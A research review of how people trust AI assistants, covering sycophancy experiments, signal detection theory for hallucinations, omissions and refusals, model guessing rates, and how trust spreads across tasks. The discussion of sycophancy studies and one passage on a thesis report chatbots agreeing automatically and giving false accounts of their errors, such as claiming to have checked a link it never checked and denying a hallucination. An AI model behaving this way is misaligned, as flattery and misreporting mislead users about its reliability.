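Cheng and colleagues found that agreement raised trust, while Carro found that it lowered trust. The results most likely differ because Carro's participants noticed that the model agreed automatically. A model soon looks mechanical if it agrees with every guess about Napoleon or calls every remark an excellent point. The supportive replies about personal conflicts in Cheng's study gave reasons, which made them seem impartial. People who believe an assistant is impartial take its agreement as a sign that it is reliable. Once they see that it would have agreed anyway, they lose that reason to trust it, and it also looks dishonest.

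This would also fit the slight preference for the less sycophantic chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's study. A moderate amount of agreement may increase trust until the user notices the pattern. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 54 other models, all of which gave more considerations for the user's side than against it. They suggest that developers may already have set sycophancy near the level that users like best.

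Whether users can check the facts also matters. A participant who learns that Napoleon died in May knows that a model was wrong to agree on March. A user who describes a quarrel with a sister can't look up the correct answer in the same way, and other people they ask may also hear only one side. Users are therefore most likely to mistake agreement for competence when they get no feedback.

Users may also want different things from different questions. Someone who asks for a date wants the right one and gains nothing from a wrong answer that agrees with them. Someone who describes a family quarrel may want comfort as well as judgement. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, reports that sycophantic AI gave emotional support immediately in studies with 3,075 participants, including one that lasted three weeks. People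 may come to trust such an assistant because it met that need. However, Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between objective and subjective tasks in how the chatbot affected choices, so whether a question has a factual answer does not always change the chatbot's effect. Their subjective tasks were mostly about money and policy, where participants had less need for comfort.

The studies also compared the agreeing model with different alternatives: a critic in the personal conflicts, a balanced chatbot in the discussion of driverless cars, and a mostly accurate chatbot on the factual questions. An agreeing model can more easily seem trustworthy when the alternative has just called the user immoral than when it gives the correct answer. This difference alone could produce some of the conflicting results, even if people responded to agreement in the same way everywhere.

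An experiment that varies agreement and accuracy separately could settle much of this. *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy* (Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran, 2026) describes a registered plan for one with 800 US adults. Participants answer multiple-choice questions and rate AI answers that are right or wrong and that agree or disagree with their own. Some participants learn the correct answer before rating the AI's, and others only afterwards. If only those who don't yet know the correct answer give higher ratings to wrong answers that agree with them, they are mistaking agreement for accuracy. If those who already know it do the same, they value the agreement itself, and feedback would not be enough to stop them from rewarding it.

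## Invented answers compared with false alarms and misses

An assistant can make a false statement by confirming a tenant's misreading of a lease. It can also invent facts unprompted, leave out important ones, or decline questions it could have answered. Research on warning systems suggests that people respond differently to two aids that are right equally often if one raises false alarms and the other misses real events. If the same holds for language models, the number of errors alone won't predict how much people trust them.

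### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory describes how a person or machine decides from imperfect evidence whether an event is present. A warning system is right if it sounds during a fault (a hit) or stays silent when there is none (a correct rejection). It is wrong if it stays silent during a fault (a miss) or sounds when there is none (a false alarm).

An alarm system sounds when the evidence passes a threshold. A smoke alarm with a lower threshold misses fewer fires but also goes off more often for burnt toast, so moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. Reducing both requires a better sensor or a better way of interpreting its readings.

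The share of alarms that are real also depends on the base rate, which is how often faults occur. Suppose faults occur in 5 percent of cases, and the system sounds an alarm for 90 percent of faults and 10 percent of normal cases. In 1,000 cases, it will sound for 45 of the 50 faults and for 95 of the 950 normal cases, so only 45 of the 140 alarms, or 32 percent, are real. It will stay silent in the other 860 cases, and 855 of those will have no fault. If half of all cases were faults, 90 percent of the same system's alarms would be real.

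A higher threshold would make the alarms more believable. Under the usual assumption that the evidence follows two normal distributions with the same spread, if only 1 percent of fault-free cases exceeded the threshold, about 76 percent of the alarms would be real. But the system would miss about 20 of the 50 faults instead of five.

### Compliance and reliance on silence

In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler distinguish two ways people respond to a warning system. Compliance is the tendency to act when the system sounds, and reliance is the tendency not to act while it is silent. "Reliance on silence" is a clearer name for the second, because "reliance" usually covers any use of a system's output.

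Meyer had argued earlier that compliance should depend only on how often alarms are real, and reliance on silence only on how often silence is right, so the two should be independent. In the example above, an operator should check an alarm before acting on it but can safely ignore the equipment the rest of the time.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people behave this way. They had 32 students use a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a gauge. The students had to press a key when the gauge's reading left a safe range, which took some mental arithmetic to work out. The reading left the range in 40 of the 80 scored trials.

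One group had no aid, and another had an aid that was always right. The other two groups each had an aid that was right in 60 percent of trials, one prone to false alarms and the other to misses. The first announced all 40 failures but also raised 32 false alarms. The second raised no false alarms but announced only eight of the 40 failures. An alarm from the first aid was therefore right in 40 of 72 cases, as was silence from the second. Participants knew which kind of error to expect, and the screen showed them after each trial whether their response had been correct.

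The table shows how quickly participants reported a failure after a correct alarm and how well they distinguished failures from normal readings overall, measured by d′ (higher is better). The group without an aid heard no alarms, so its response time comes from the matching trials.

| Aid | Seconds to report a failure after a correct alarm | Detection of failures (d′) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 3.03 |
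| Always right | 0.41 | 3.20 |
| Prone to misses | 0.37 | 2.61 |
| Prone to false alarms | 1.69 | 2.04 |

Misses affected only how much participants relied on the aid's silence, as Meyer's argument implies. Participants watched the gauge more closely but still responded to the aid's few alarms at once. False alarms affected responses to both silence and alarms. Participants were slow to act on alarms, and they seem to have kept checking the gauge while the aid was silent, even though it never missed a failure. In trials with no failure and no alarm, they followed the ball significantly less well than participants with the perfect aid. They also detected failures less well than participants with no aid.

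Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms do more harm than misses. This may be because false alarms are easier to notice. An operator can see immediately that an alarm was false, but may discover a miss only at the end of the trial, if at all. The operator may then decide that the aid is generally unreliable and trust it less even when it is silent. The team also suggests that the extra sounds may have distracted participants, or that participants looked at the gauge in advance to be ready for the next alarm. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Participants learned the truth after every trial, so they soon found out about any misses.

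Participants noticed false alarms and had been told to expect them, but still followed 35 percent of them. They accepted only 5 percent of the misses, when there should have been an alarm but wasn't. These figures are imprecise because each group had only about eight people.

Related experiments mostly support the distinction between the two responses but not their complete independence. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, an earlier study by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, tracked where participants looked during simulated drone flights. Frequent false alarms drew their attention to the gauges and away from their other tasks, an effect expected of frequent misses. Rice and McCarley later found the same pattern as Dixon and colleagues. In another experiment, both kinds of error affected both responses, but false alarms disrupted compliance more and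 misses disrupted reliance on silence more.

These experiments measured behaviour, not stated trust. In a mine-detection task where people got advice from both a human and an automated aid, the aid's false-alarm rate did not affect how much they trusted the aid.

How obvious an error is may matter as much as its type. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* cites work by Wiegmann and by Madhavan and colleagues as evidence that people's dependence on an aid can vary with how obvious its mistakes are. Errors on easy tasks are the most obvious because the operator knows the answer. Someone who sees an aid miss a tank in plain view may well doubt that it can find a camouflaged one. That doubt is justified only if tasks that are easy for people are also easy for the machine.

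### Inventions, omissions and refusals

The scheme fits a language model best when the model's task is to give warnings. Suppose a tenant asks an assistant to point out any unfair clauses in a lease. Flagging a fair clause is a false alarm, and failing to flag an unfair one is a miss. The tenant complies with the assistant by challenging a clause it flagged, and relies on it by signing because it flagged nothing.

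Most questions ask for information instead. A hallucination in the answer resembles a false alarm, because the assistant asserts something untrue. But users often fail to notice it, as operators often fail to notice a miss. An operator who hears a false alarm can check the gauge and see a normal reading, whereas a tenant who reads about an invented legal rule has no such instrument to check, and the sentence looks like the true ones around it.

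De Kock's (2025) master's thesis on customer-service chatbots, *The Impact of GenAI-Disclosure on the Evaluation of Chatbot Conversations*, ranks failures by how easily users can recognize them. A reply such as "Sorry, I don't understand" is the easiest to recognize. A truthful answer to the wrong question is slightly harder, and a hallucination is very hard because the user must already know the correct information. In the experiment, trust rose after a successful conversation and fell significantly after a failed one. The failures were all answers to the wrong question. De Kock left out hallucinations partly because users cannot detect them, so the fall in trust shows how people respond to visible errors.

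An omission resembles a miss. For example, an assistant may correctly explain how much notice a tenant must give but not mention that the notice must be in writing. Newer models still make such errors. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, reports in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on one part of a coding benchmark, where it was more likely to omit key facts. Omissions may be even harder to notice than inventions because the answer contains no false statement for the user to check.

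A refusal is neither a false alarm nor a miss. People take a silent smoke alarm to mean that there is no fire. An assistant that answers a tenant's question about a lease with "I don't know" makes no claim about the lease, so it cannot mislead the tenant about it. The refusal may still be a failure if the assistant could have answered, but the tenant knows immediately that the question went unanswered.

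The comparison also fails because an alarm is either on or off, while an answer can contain dozens of claims. For one question in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, an experiment on warnings, the correct answer was that the Sun looks white from space because there is no atmosphere to scatter its light. A slightly false version kept the point about the atmosphere but changed the color to pale violet. Calling that whole answer a false alarm would ignore the part that was correct.

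A false-alarm rate also requires a count of the occasions when the system could have raised a false alarm. Researchers can count the trials in which a gauge was normal, but they have no way to count the false statements an assistant could have made and didn't.

### How often models guess

Signal detection works better for the narrower decision of whether to answer a question. The event to detect is that the model can answer correctly, and giving an answer counts as the alarm. A wrong answer is then a false alarm. A refusal is a miss if the model could have answered correctly and a correct rejection if it could not.

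Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering. It includes a measure close to a false-alarm rate, which the firm calls the hallucination rate:

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions not attempted)

"Guessing rate" is a plainer name, because the figure shows how often a model gives a wrong answer when it does not give a correct one. The rate varies widely among leading models. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) lists October 2026 rates of 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 percent for its Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50 percent for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis measured 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol.

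The share of a model's answers that are wrong depends on its guessing rate and, as with alarms, on a base rate, here how many questions it answers correctly. A guessing rate of 59 percent therefore does not mean that 59 percent of the model's answers are wrong. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, and neither gives any partly correct answers.

| Result for 100 questions | Guessing rate of 59% | Guessing rate of 4% |
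|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 23.6 | 1.6 |
| Refusals | 16.4 | 38.4 |
| Share of given answers that are wrong | 28% | 2.6% |

Real models also differ in how much they know, so a model that guesses less isn't necessarily more useful. Artificial Analysis combines right and wrong answers in a net score, with no penalty for refusals. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 and Gemini 4 Argon scored 46. If the net score is correct answers minus wrong answers per 100 questions, the published figures imply that Opus gave about 65 correct answers and 17 wrong ones, while Argon gave about 48 correct answers and 2 wrong ones.

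Like the two unreliable aids in the gauge experiment, the two models have similar overall scores but fail in different ways, so users might judge them very differently. Suppose users notice every refusal but only 30 percent of wrong answers, the invented value for hard-to-see errors in the noticing model. Ignoring partly correct answers, they would notice about 23 failures per 100 questions from Opus and about 50 from Argon. But they would not notice about 12 wrong answers from Opus and one or two from Argon. Users who judged the models by the failures they noticed would therefore prefer Opus, even though it misled them more often.

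These numbers overstate how often either kind of failure happens in ordinary use, because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy for the models, leaving harder questions than most people ask. The calculation also doesn't account for the possibility that people forgive a refusal more readily than an error.

### Obvious and subtle inventions

The experiment in *Fakes of Varying Shades* also measured how often people recognized false answers. Each of the 419 participants saw 18 questions with answers from GPT-3.5: six correct, six with subtle inventions and six with more noticeable ones. For example, the most noticeable inventions about the Sun were that it is neon green and that space agencies had kept this secret. About half the participants saw a warning with every answer that it might contain inaccurate information about people, places or facts. Participants rated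 each answer's accuracy from 1 to 5.

| Type of answer | Average rating, no warning | Average rating, warning | Recognized as false, no warning | Recognized as false, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.98 | 4.00 | – | – |
| Subtle invention | 3.29 | 3.13 | 25% | 32% |
| Noticeable invention | 2.56 | 2.30 | 48% | 57% |

Participants recognized noticeable inventions about twice as often as subtle ones, which supports the older point about obvious errors. But they still missed about half of the noticeable ones. An assistant's false statement is therefore much harder to notice than a false alarm about a gauge.

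In signal detection terms, the reader is now the detector and a false answer is the event to detect. Ratings of the correct answers did not fall, so the warning seems to have helped readers tell false answers from correct ones, not just made them more suspicious of every answer.

The improvement was small. Participants could also like, dislike or share each answer. The warning led them to dislike more of the false answers, but it did not significantly reduce how many they liked or shared. Across the two groups, participants liked 52 percent of the answers with subtle inventions.

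The warning may also have worked unusually well because participants had to rate the accuracy of every answer beside it. In the studies of conversational style, a warning icon and a disclaimer had little effect. The researchers also had GPT-3.5 write the false answers on purpose, and some contained clues such as the word "surprisingly" or talk of secret revelations. An assistant's ordinary mistakes are unlikely to contain such clues, so they may be harder to recognize.

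### Trust after a noticed invention

Noticing a hallucination does not always lower trust. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their everyday experience with language models. Of the 187 who used them, 68 percent said they had encountered hallucinations, 18 percent said they had not, and 14 percent were unsure. One participant had not noticed any but could not rule them out, which is reasonable because these errors are hard to see.

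When asked how hallucinations had affected their trust, 49 percent of participants reported no change, 20 percent a small loss and 31 percent a large loss. The 49 percent may include people who had never noticed a hallucination, so it does not show that half of users keep their trust after noticing one. Some participants had not known that hallucinations existed until the survey showed them an example, so hallucinations had not reduced their trust during use. One of them then felt insecure about every answer they had ever received from AI. This reaction resembles the general distrust that Dixon and colleagues suggested false alarms might cause.

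Other participants limited their distrust to particular uses. About 11 percent said they consciously adjusted their trust to the situation. One trusted the information completely when a mistake would not matter, but only 70 to 80 percent when it had to be correct. Another would never trust ChatGPT on important and complex questions in unfamiliar areas, but relied on it heavily for everyday questions and purchases.

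Ryser and colleagues conclude that hallucinations lead people to calibrate their trust to the context instead of distrusting everything. Their survey is better evidence that people don't distrust everything than that they calibrate their trust, because it did not measure how reliable the assistants were for each participant's questions. A person can vary their trust with the stakes and still trust an assistant too much in every situation. The answers also depend on what participants remember and how they see themselves, and the sample came largely from the university's own channels, LinkedIn and e-mail.

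Real conversations show what people do immediately after they notice an error. For a linguistics thesis, *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, Erdal (2025) searched a public collection of about a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. The search terms were phrases such as "wrong" in users' messages and repeated apologies from the chatbot. Erdal found 24 conversations in which the user pointed out an error and then kept objecting, and analysed six of them closely.

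Some of these users said they knew otherwise, some tested the chatbot with a question whose answer they already knew, some asked why it had made the mistake, and some complained to it. Such tests give users some of the feedback that ordinary use lacks.

The chatbot's replies could hide what had gone wrong. One user asked for a link to a page of laptop drivers and received several that did not work. After the user complained, the chatbot suggested that the link might have changed since it last checked, although it had never checked. Someone who believed this would blame the website and think no less of the chatbot's ability. In another conversation, a user corrected the asteroid number the chatbot had given and asked whether it had hallucinated. The chatbot apologized for the wrong number but denied hallucinating.

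An apology or correction is also poor evidence that the model has recognized its error. Erdal describes an earlier experiment by Pütz and Esposito in which a chatbot wrongly stated that 9791 is not prime. It apologized and gave the right answer when asked whether it was sure, but when asked again, it apologized and returned to the wrong one. A smoke alarm gives no explanation that could persuade an operator to excuse a false alarm, and its reading does not change when the operator seems doubtful.

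Erdal selected 24 conversations in which the user had recognized an error and stayed to argue about it. This leaves out people who noticed nothing, or who noticed and left, so the conversations do not show how often people notice errors or how much trust they lose. Newer models may also explain their mistakes better than GPT-3.5 did.

### Which older predictions transfer

When people learn that a statement was false, their compliance should fall, as it does after false alarms. The betting game with confident errors supports this, since participants learned the truth after each answer and then bet less. But an invented answer cannot reduce compliance if nobody notices that it is invented, and people overlook many invented answers even when looking for them.

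The ranking of false alarms as more harmful than misses does not carry over directly to assistants. If false alarms did more harm in the older experiments because they were easier to notice, the ranking for assistants would depend on how noticeable the errors are rather than on their type. Refusals and obvious inventions would then reduce trust the most, and subtle inventions and omissions the least. The evidence for this is still thin. First-person hedges, which resemble mild refusals, made people less willing to use a medical search engine but hardly changed their beliefs about its ability.

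If the older findings hold for assistants, someone who catches an assistant inventing a fact should also become less willing to assume that it has left nothing out. None of the three user studies tested this, because all of them concerned statements the assistant had made. Researchers could test it with the lease task by giving participants an assistant that either flags harmless clauses or misses harmful ones, and showing half the participants a corrected copy after each lease. The time participants then spend reading unflagged clauses would measure how much they rely on the assistant's silence, much as the joystick task did for students watching the gauge.

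## How trust spreads from one task to another

Trust generalization is the spread of trust from one task, or one part of a system, to others. Someone with a question about a lease, for example, has often used an assistant for other things first. If it has been fixing their spreadsheets for months, they may expect it to understand leases too. If it once failed to count the letters in a word, they may not ask it about the lease at all.

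The older research seldom had to consider how trust spreads between tasks. Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016) point out in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* that earlier work on automated aids paired operators with single devices. An aid with a single task needed only one reliability figure, which an operator could learn by working with it for long enough. A general-purpose assistant's reliability differs for each kind of question. Users see only the answers they ask for, and they learn whether those were right only when the task provides feedback.

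### Uneven ability

The best-known early evidence that language models have uneven abilities is a 2023 field experiment with management consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) summarizes the experiment as showing that AI substantially improved the consultants' performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that seemed similar. Dell'Acqua's team called the boundary between the two kinds of task a "jagged technological frontier". Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, add that the consultants lost productivity when they misjudged whether a task was beyond the model.

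That experiment used GPT-4, which is now old, but researchers have since found other kinds of unevenness. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists studies in which larger models did worse on some tests, extra reasoning steps lowered accuracy, or performance collapsed as problems became more complex.

People have uneven abilities too, but in familiar ways. Nearly everyone who can do calculus can also add. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that AI systems lack some of the mental processes behind human performance, so people's intuitions are badly wrong about how a system's behaviour will carry over from task to task.

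### Several aids on one screen

A few older experiments gave people more than one aid and compared two ways of trusting such a system. With component-specific trust, an operator judges each aid by its own record, so a failure in one doesn't affect trust in the others. With system-wide trust, the operator treats all the aids as one machine, so a failure in one lowers trust in all of them.

Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, had 36 participants fly a simulated drone while monitoring two gauges. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and the aids differed in reliability. Participants seemed to form one impression of how reliable the whole system was, rather than judging each aid separately. However, the unreliable aid made up half the system, so a general loss of trust was not a large overreaction.

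Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark increased the number of gauges to eight in *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Reveal the Contagion Effects* (2013). *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, a conference paper on this design by Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013), describes one aid that was right 70 percent of the time and seven that were always right. The average reliability was about 96 percent, so a participant who averaged the aids should have lost very little trust. Yet the unreliable aid changed how participants responded to the perfect ones. Its false alarms did more damage than its misses, affecting participants' compliance with the other aids' alarms and their reliance on the other aids' silence.

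The effect also appears when people only imagine a failure. Rice and colleagues asked 94 US participants to imagine a flight. For some, the oxygen masks dropped by mistake, while the rest imagined the same flight without the failure. Winter, Rice and Reid had used the same scenario in *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust*. Participants then rated their trust in the masks, autopilot, flaps, landing gear and video screens. In a second study, another 120 participants imagined a trip in a rental car, and for some of them the car had a faulty low-fuel light. In both studies, distrust spread to devices about which participants had no information.

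But trust fell significantly more for some devices than for others, so participants did not treat the aircraft or the car as a single machine. It is reasonable for distrust to spread to some extent, though it is hard to know how much. One company maintains all the parts of a rental car, so a broken warning light is some evidence that it does the job badly. An assistant's answers have even more in common, because the same model usually produces all of them.

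### A good record in the wrong task

Suppose a user asks an assistant for ten pieces of code, runs them, and finds that nine work. The user then asks for 20 legal citations and expects 90 percent of them to be right too, with about two wrong. But the assistant gets only 60 percent of citations right, so about eight are wrong.

The user's trust responds to performance. If only six of the ten pieces of code had worked, the user would have expected 60 percent of the citations to be right. A researcher who compared the two cases would find that better performance led to much more trust, as in the older studies. But the citations are equally accurate in both cases, and the user who saw more code fail trusts them the right amount only by accident.

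This mistake also makes the user less likely to check citations and discover it, because checking seems only a quarter as useful to someone who thinks the chance of an error is 10 percent instead of 40. Even a user who checked ten citations and found four wrong might not fully correct the mistake. If they thought of the assistant as having one overall reliability, they would now count 15 right answers out of 20 across both tasks, or 75 percent, which is too low for code and too high for citations. If they had run 100 pieces of code with the same success rate, the ten citations would lower the overall figure only to 87 percent.

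*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) calls it a fallacy of composition to infer competence across a whole range of tasks from success on some of them. The inference is more reliable when it is made about people, because their skills often depend on abilities they use in many tasks.

### How much expectation people carry over

The user in the example transfers their whole expectation from code to citations. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured how much people actually transfer. In the study, 240 US participants did three tasks in random order with the same simulated assistant: judging whether sentences were grammatical, planning a day trip and answering questions about pictures. The assistant was scripted to be right 30 percent of the time on grammar, 60 percent on travel and 90 percent on pictures.

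Each task had ten rounds. In each round, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time. Participants whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate about 3 points higher in the main analysis and about 4 points higher in a simpler analysis. At that rate, a user who had seen the AI succeed at coding nine times out of ten instead of six would expect its citations to be right 9 to 13 percentage points more often, not 30.

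Some of this relation may come from people who give high estimates for everything, although the main analysis partly allowed for that. Stronger evidence comes from an analysis that left out the earlier estimates, in which the AI's actual accuracy on one task predicted participants' first estimate on the next. The tasks came in random order, so differences between people are unlikely to explain this result. Participants' estimates also affected their reliance on the AI, since those who thought it was more accurate let it answer more often.

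Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over of trust as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That standard seems too strict for someone who knows nothing else about the assistant. The larger problem may be that people are slow to correct a wrong starting point. Within each task, participants changed their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule required. Unlike the user with the legal citations, they saw the correct answer after every round.

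Two other studies also suggest that people are slow to learn where a system is weak. Participants in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they were not. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), people worked with a language-model agent that planned and carried out everyday tasks. They tended to trust it overall, which was appropriate when its plan was good, but they failed to adjust their trust when the plan was poor.

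### What people infer from a single answer

Trust spreads more readily to some tasks than to others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied when seeing a model's answer to one question changes people's expectations about its answer to another. Participants first estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 sets used to test language models, on subjects including law, chemistry and logic puzzles.

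For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, participants did not change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs more likely to change people's minds, and used many of these in the later stages of the survey. They collected 18,972 responses in total.

People's inferences followed a pattern. Given one pair of questions where the first answer had changed people's estimates and one where it had not, BERT correctly distinguished them about 81 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for a method that used only whether the model's first answer was right. BERT predicted that a wrong answer about chemistry would probably lower people's confidence in an answer about metabolism, but that a right answer about a television sitcom would not change their confidence in an answer about arithmetic. A user who goes from code to legal citations may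 therefore carry over less trust than one who goes from code to spreadsheet formulas.

People can make sensible inferences about a language model and still be wrong. Vafa and colleagues found cases in which participants saw a correct answer from Llama 2 and became more confident that it would get another question right, but it got that question wrong. In one case, the model worked out an economic quantity correctly but failed at basic arithmetic. In another, it kept track of players swapping positions in a football team but failed on an almost identical puzzle.

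The team argues that such errors can make a more capable model worse in practice. For example, one model might be able to do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable calculus. Users who see the second model solve a multivariable problem may give it single-variable problems too. They would then get more wrong answers than from the first model, which they would use only for arithmetic.

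To test this, Vafa and colleagues compared eight real models with people's expectations, as predicted by BERT. GPT-4 matched those expectations best when right and wrong answers counted equally. It matched them worst when errors counted as heavily as they would for someone who used a model only if they were 99 percent sure of it. This reversal is weaker evidence than it seems, because all eight models' scores then lay between .379 and .392 and came from 500 sampled pairs of questions. The study clearly shows that people generalize in ways that don't fit how models behave, but it is less certain whether they are more wrong about stronger models.

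### Tasks that people find hard

One way to predict where an assistant will fail is to ask how hard the task would be for a person. Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether people do this, using 414 multiple-choice problems from school mathematics tests. They measured each problem's human difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT answered 82 percent of the problems correctly, and its success was unrelated to human difficulty.

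The study's 911 participants each estimated ChatGPT's chance of success on ten problems. Their average estimate was 80 percent, which was almost exactly right. But they expected about 90 percent on the easiest problems and 65 percent on the hardest, when the true rate was around 80 percent at every level of difficulty. They trusted ChatGPT too much on easy problems and too little on hard ones. These errors cancelled out in the average, so a study that compared only average trust with average reliability would have found excellent calibration.

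Dreyfuss and Raux explain this with a model from educational testing, in which each test-taker has one level of ability and each problem has one level of difficulty. As an invented example, suppose a helper is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong helper solves 99 percent of easy problems and 60 percent of hard ones, while a weak helper solves 90 percent of easy problems and 20 percent of hard ones. The table shows what a user should conclude from a single answer.

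| What the user sees | Chance of this from a strong helper | Chance of this from a weak helper | Chance that the helper is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem, right | 99% | 90% | 52% |
| Easy problem, wrong | 1% | 10% | 9% |
| Hard problem, right | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| Hard problem, wrong | 40% | 80% | 33% |

Failing an easy problem and solving a hard one are the most informative results when judging a student, but not when judging a machine whose errors are unrelated to how hard people find a problem. If such a machine is equally likely to be a strong one that solves 90 percent of all problems or a weak one that solves 70 percent, any failure should lower the chance that it is strong from 50 to 25 percent, however easy the problem looks.

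Participants reasoned about ChatGPT much as they would about a student. In another part of the experiment, they saw one of its answers and then revised their estimate for a different problem. The results imply that a success on a hard problem raised their estimate by roughly 13 points more than a success on an easy one. A failure on an easy problem lowered it by roughly 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. ChatGPT's results are out of date, since newer models would make few mistakes on these problems, but people may well judge newer models in the same way.

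### One odd failure

A user can therefore lose too much trust as well as gain too much. Dreyfuss and Raux mention that ChatGPT passed a business school exam but failed to count the letter "r" in "strawberry". Someone who saw a person make that mistake would be right to doubt everything else that person said, and users of older automation drew similar conclusions from errors on easy tasks. For a language model, the mistake may be a poor guide to how well it can explain a contract.

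The two researchers tested this reaction with Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and raising children. They showed 905 parents and expectant parents real conversations in which Dewey had misunderstood the question and given a useless answer. Half the participants saw mistakes that other parents had rated as fairly reasonable, and the other half saw equally useless answers that seemed unreasonable. If someone asked which car seat to buy, advice on where to install one would be a more reasonable mistake than advice on baby food.

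Trust fell in both groups, but the fall was 75 percent larger among those who saw the unreasonable mistakes. At the end, participants could choose a link to the chatbot or to articles on parenting. Forty-nine percent of those who had seen reasonable mistakes chose the chatbot, compared with 39 percent of those who had seen unreasonable ones. Later, 3.3 percent of the first group (about 15 people) and 1.3 percent of the second (about six) used it. Because so few people did, the difference in use is much less certain than the difference in trust.

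Parents had rated a large majority of Dewey's answers as highly useful, so participants who gave up on it were probably losing a good source of advice. They could not have known this, because they had seen only failures. But they had no good reason to react more strongly to the odd mistakes than to other mistakes, because the odd ones were no better evidence about Dewey's other answers. Odd mistakes may even be less dangerous, since nobody who asked about car seats would act on advice about baby food.

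Failures may also affect trust in other tasks more than successes do. In the data from Vafa and colleagues, BERT predicted that people would change their estimate for a randomly chosen question 46 percent of the time after a wrong answer and 32 percent of the time after a right one. Depending on which tasks they happen to try first, one user may see many successes and no failures and end up trusting an assistant with everything, while another could be put off the same assistant by one strange early answer.

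### Trust by task among students

Experienced users distinguish between tasks. Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, two-thirds of them in computer science. The students rated their trust in ChatGPT overall and for 11 tasks, on scales from 1 to 5. The table shows the correlation between trust in ChatGPT for a task and overall trust, for six of the tasks.

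| Task | Average trust | Correlation with overall trust |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising | 3.05 | −.04 |
| Coding | 3.01 | .09 |
| Gathering information | 2.86 | .23 |
| Problem-solving | 2.52 | .24 |
| Entertainment | 2.22 | .13 |
| Providing sources | 2.19 | .31 |

Students trusted ChatGPT least for providing sources, which it was known to invent. In interviews, some gave reasons based on experience. One trusted it to debug code because "either it gets it right or I still have the bug". Another stopped trusting it for complex questions after looking up its references and finding that some did not exist. He still used it to check grammar, so his distrust had spread to some tasks but not all.

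Most of the correlations between students' trust in ChatGPT for a given task and their overall trust in it are close to zero. If students had a single level of trust for the whole system, these correlations should be strong. This is evidence against purely system-wide trust, though imprecise ratings may also have weakened the correlations. The survey did not measure ChatGPT's accuracy, so it does not show whether students trusted it the right amount for each task.

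Bouyzourn and Birch take the correlation for sources, the highest of the 11, to suggest that students mistake confident output for accuracy and rely on ChatGPT too much. But the average student had little trust in its sources. The correlation shows only that students who trusted its sources more also tended to trust it more overall, perhaps because only a very trusting person would rely on it for its least trusted task. Trust in its sources could also be a result of overall trust rather than a cause.

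The students' experience probably explains some of the difference between this survey and the experiments. Most used ChatGPT more than once a week and had tried it on several tasks, while participants in the experiments judged an unfamiliar system from a few answers. Rating each task in a questionnaire may also prompt people to make distinctions they would not make during a conversation.

### One assistant or several

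People may think of an assistant as having one overall ability because it usually has one name and one writing style, whether it is correcting grammar or interpreting a contract. Lopez (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, describes an experiment on this with 82 participants and a simulated smart home with four automated components, one of which became unreliable halfway through. When a single voice assistant represented all four, participants' trust changed for every component. The loss of trust was more specific to the unreliable component when each had its own assistant.

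Dreyfuss and Raux also found that a less human-like design helped people judge tasks separately. Participants chose 60 times whether a human or an AI should solve a mathematics problem, and learned each time whether their choice had succeeded. Humans solved 78 percent of the problems marked blue and 23 percent of those marked green, while the AI solved 66 percent of each. The best policy was therefore to use the AI only for green problems. Of the participants who worked with an AI that had a name and appeared to type its answers, 55 percent ended up with this policy and 34 percent chose the AI for both colours. When the researchers presented the AI as a "black box" with no human features, 73 percent ended up with the best policy and 15 percent chose the AI for both colours.

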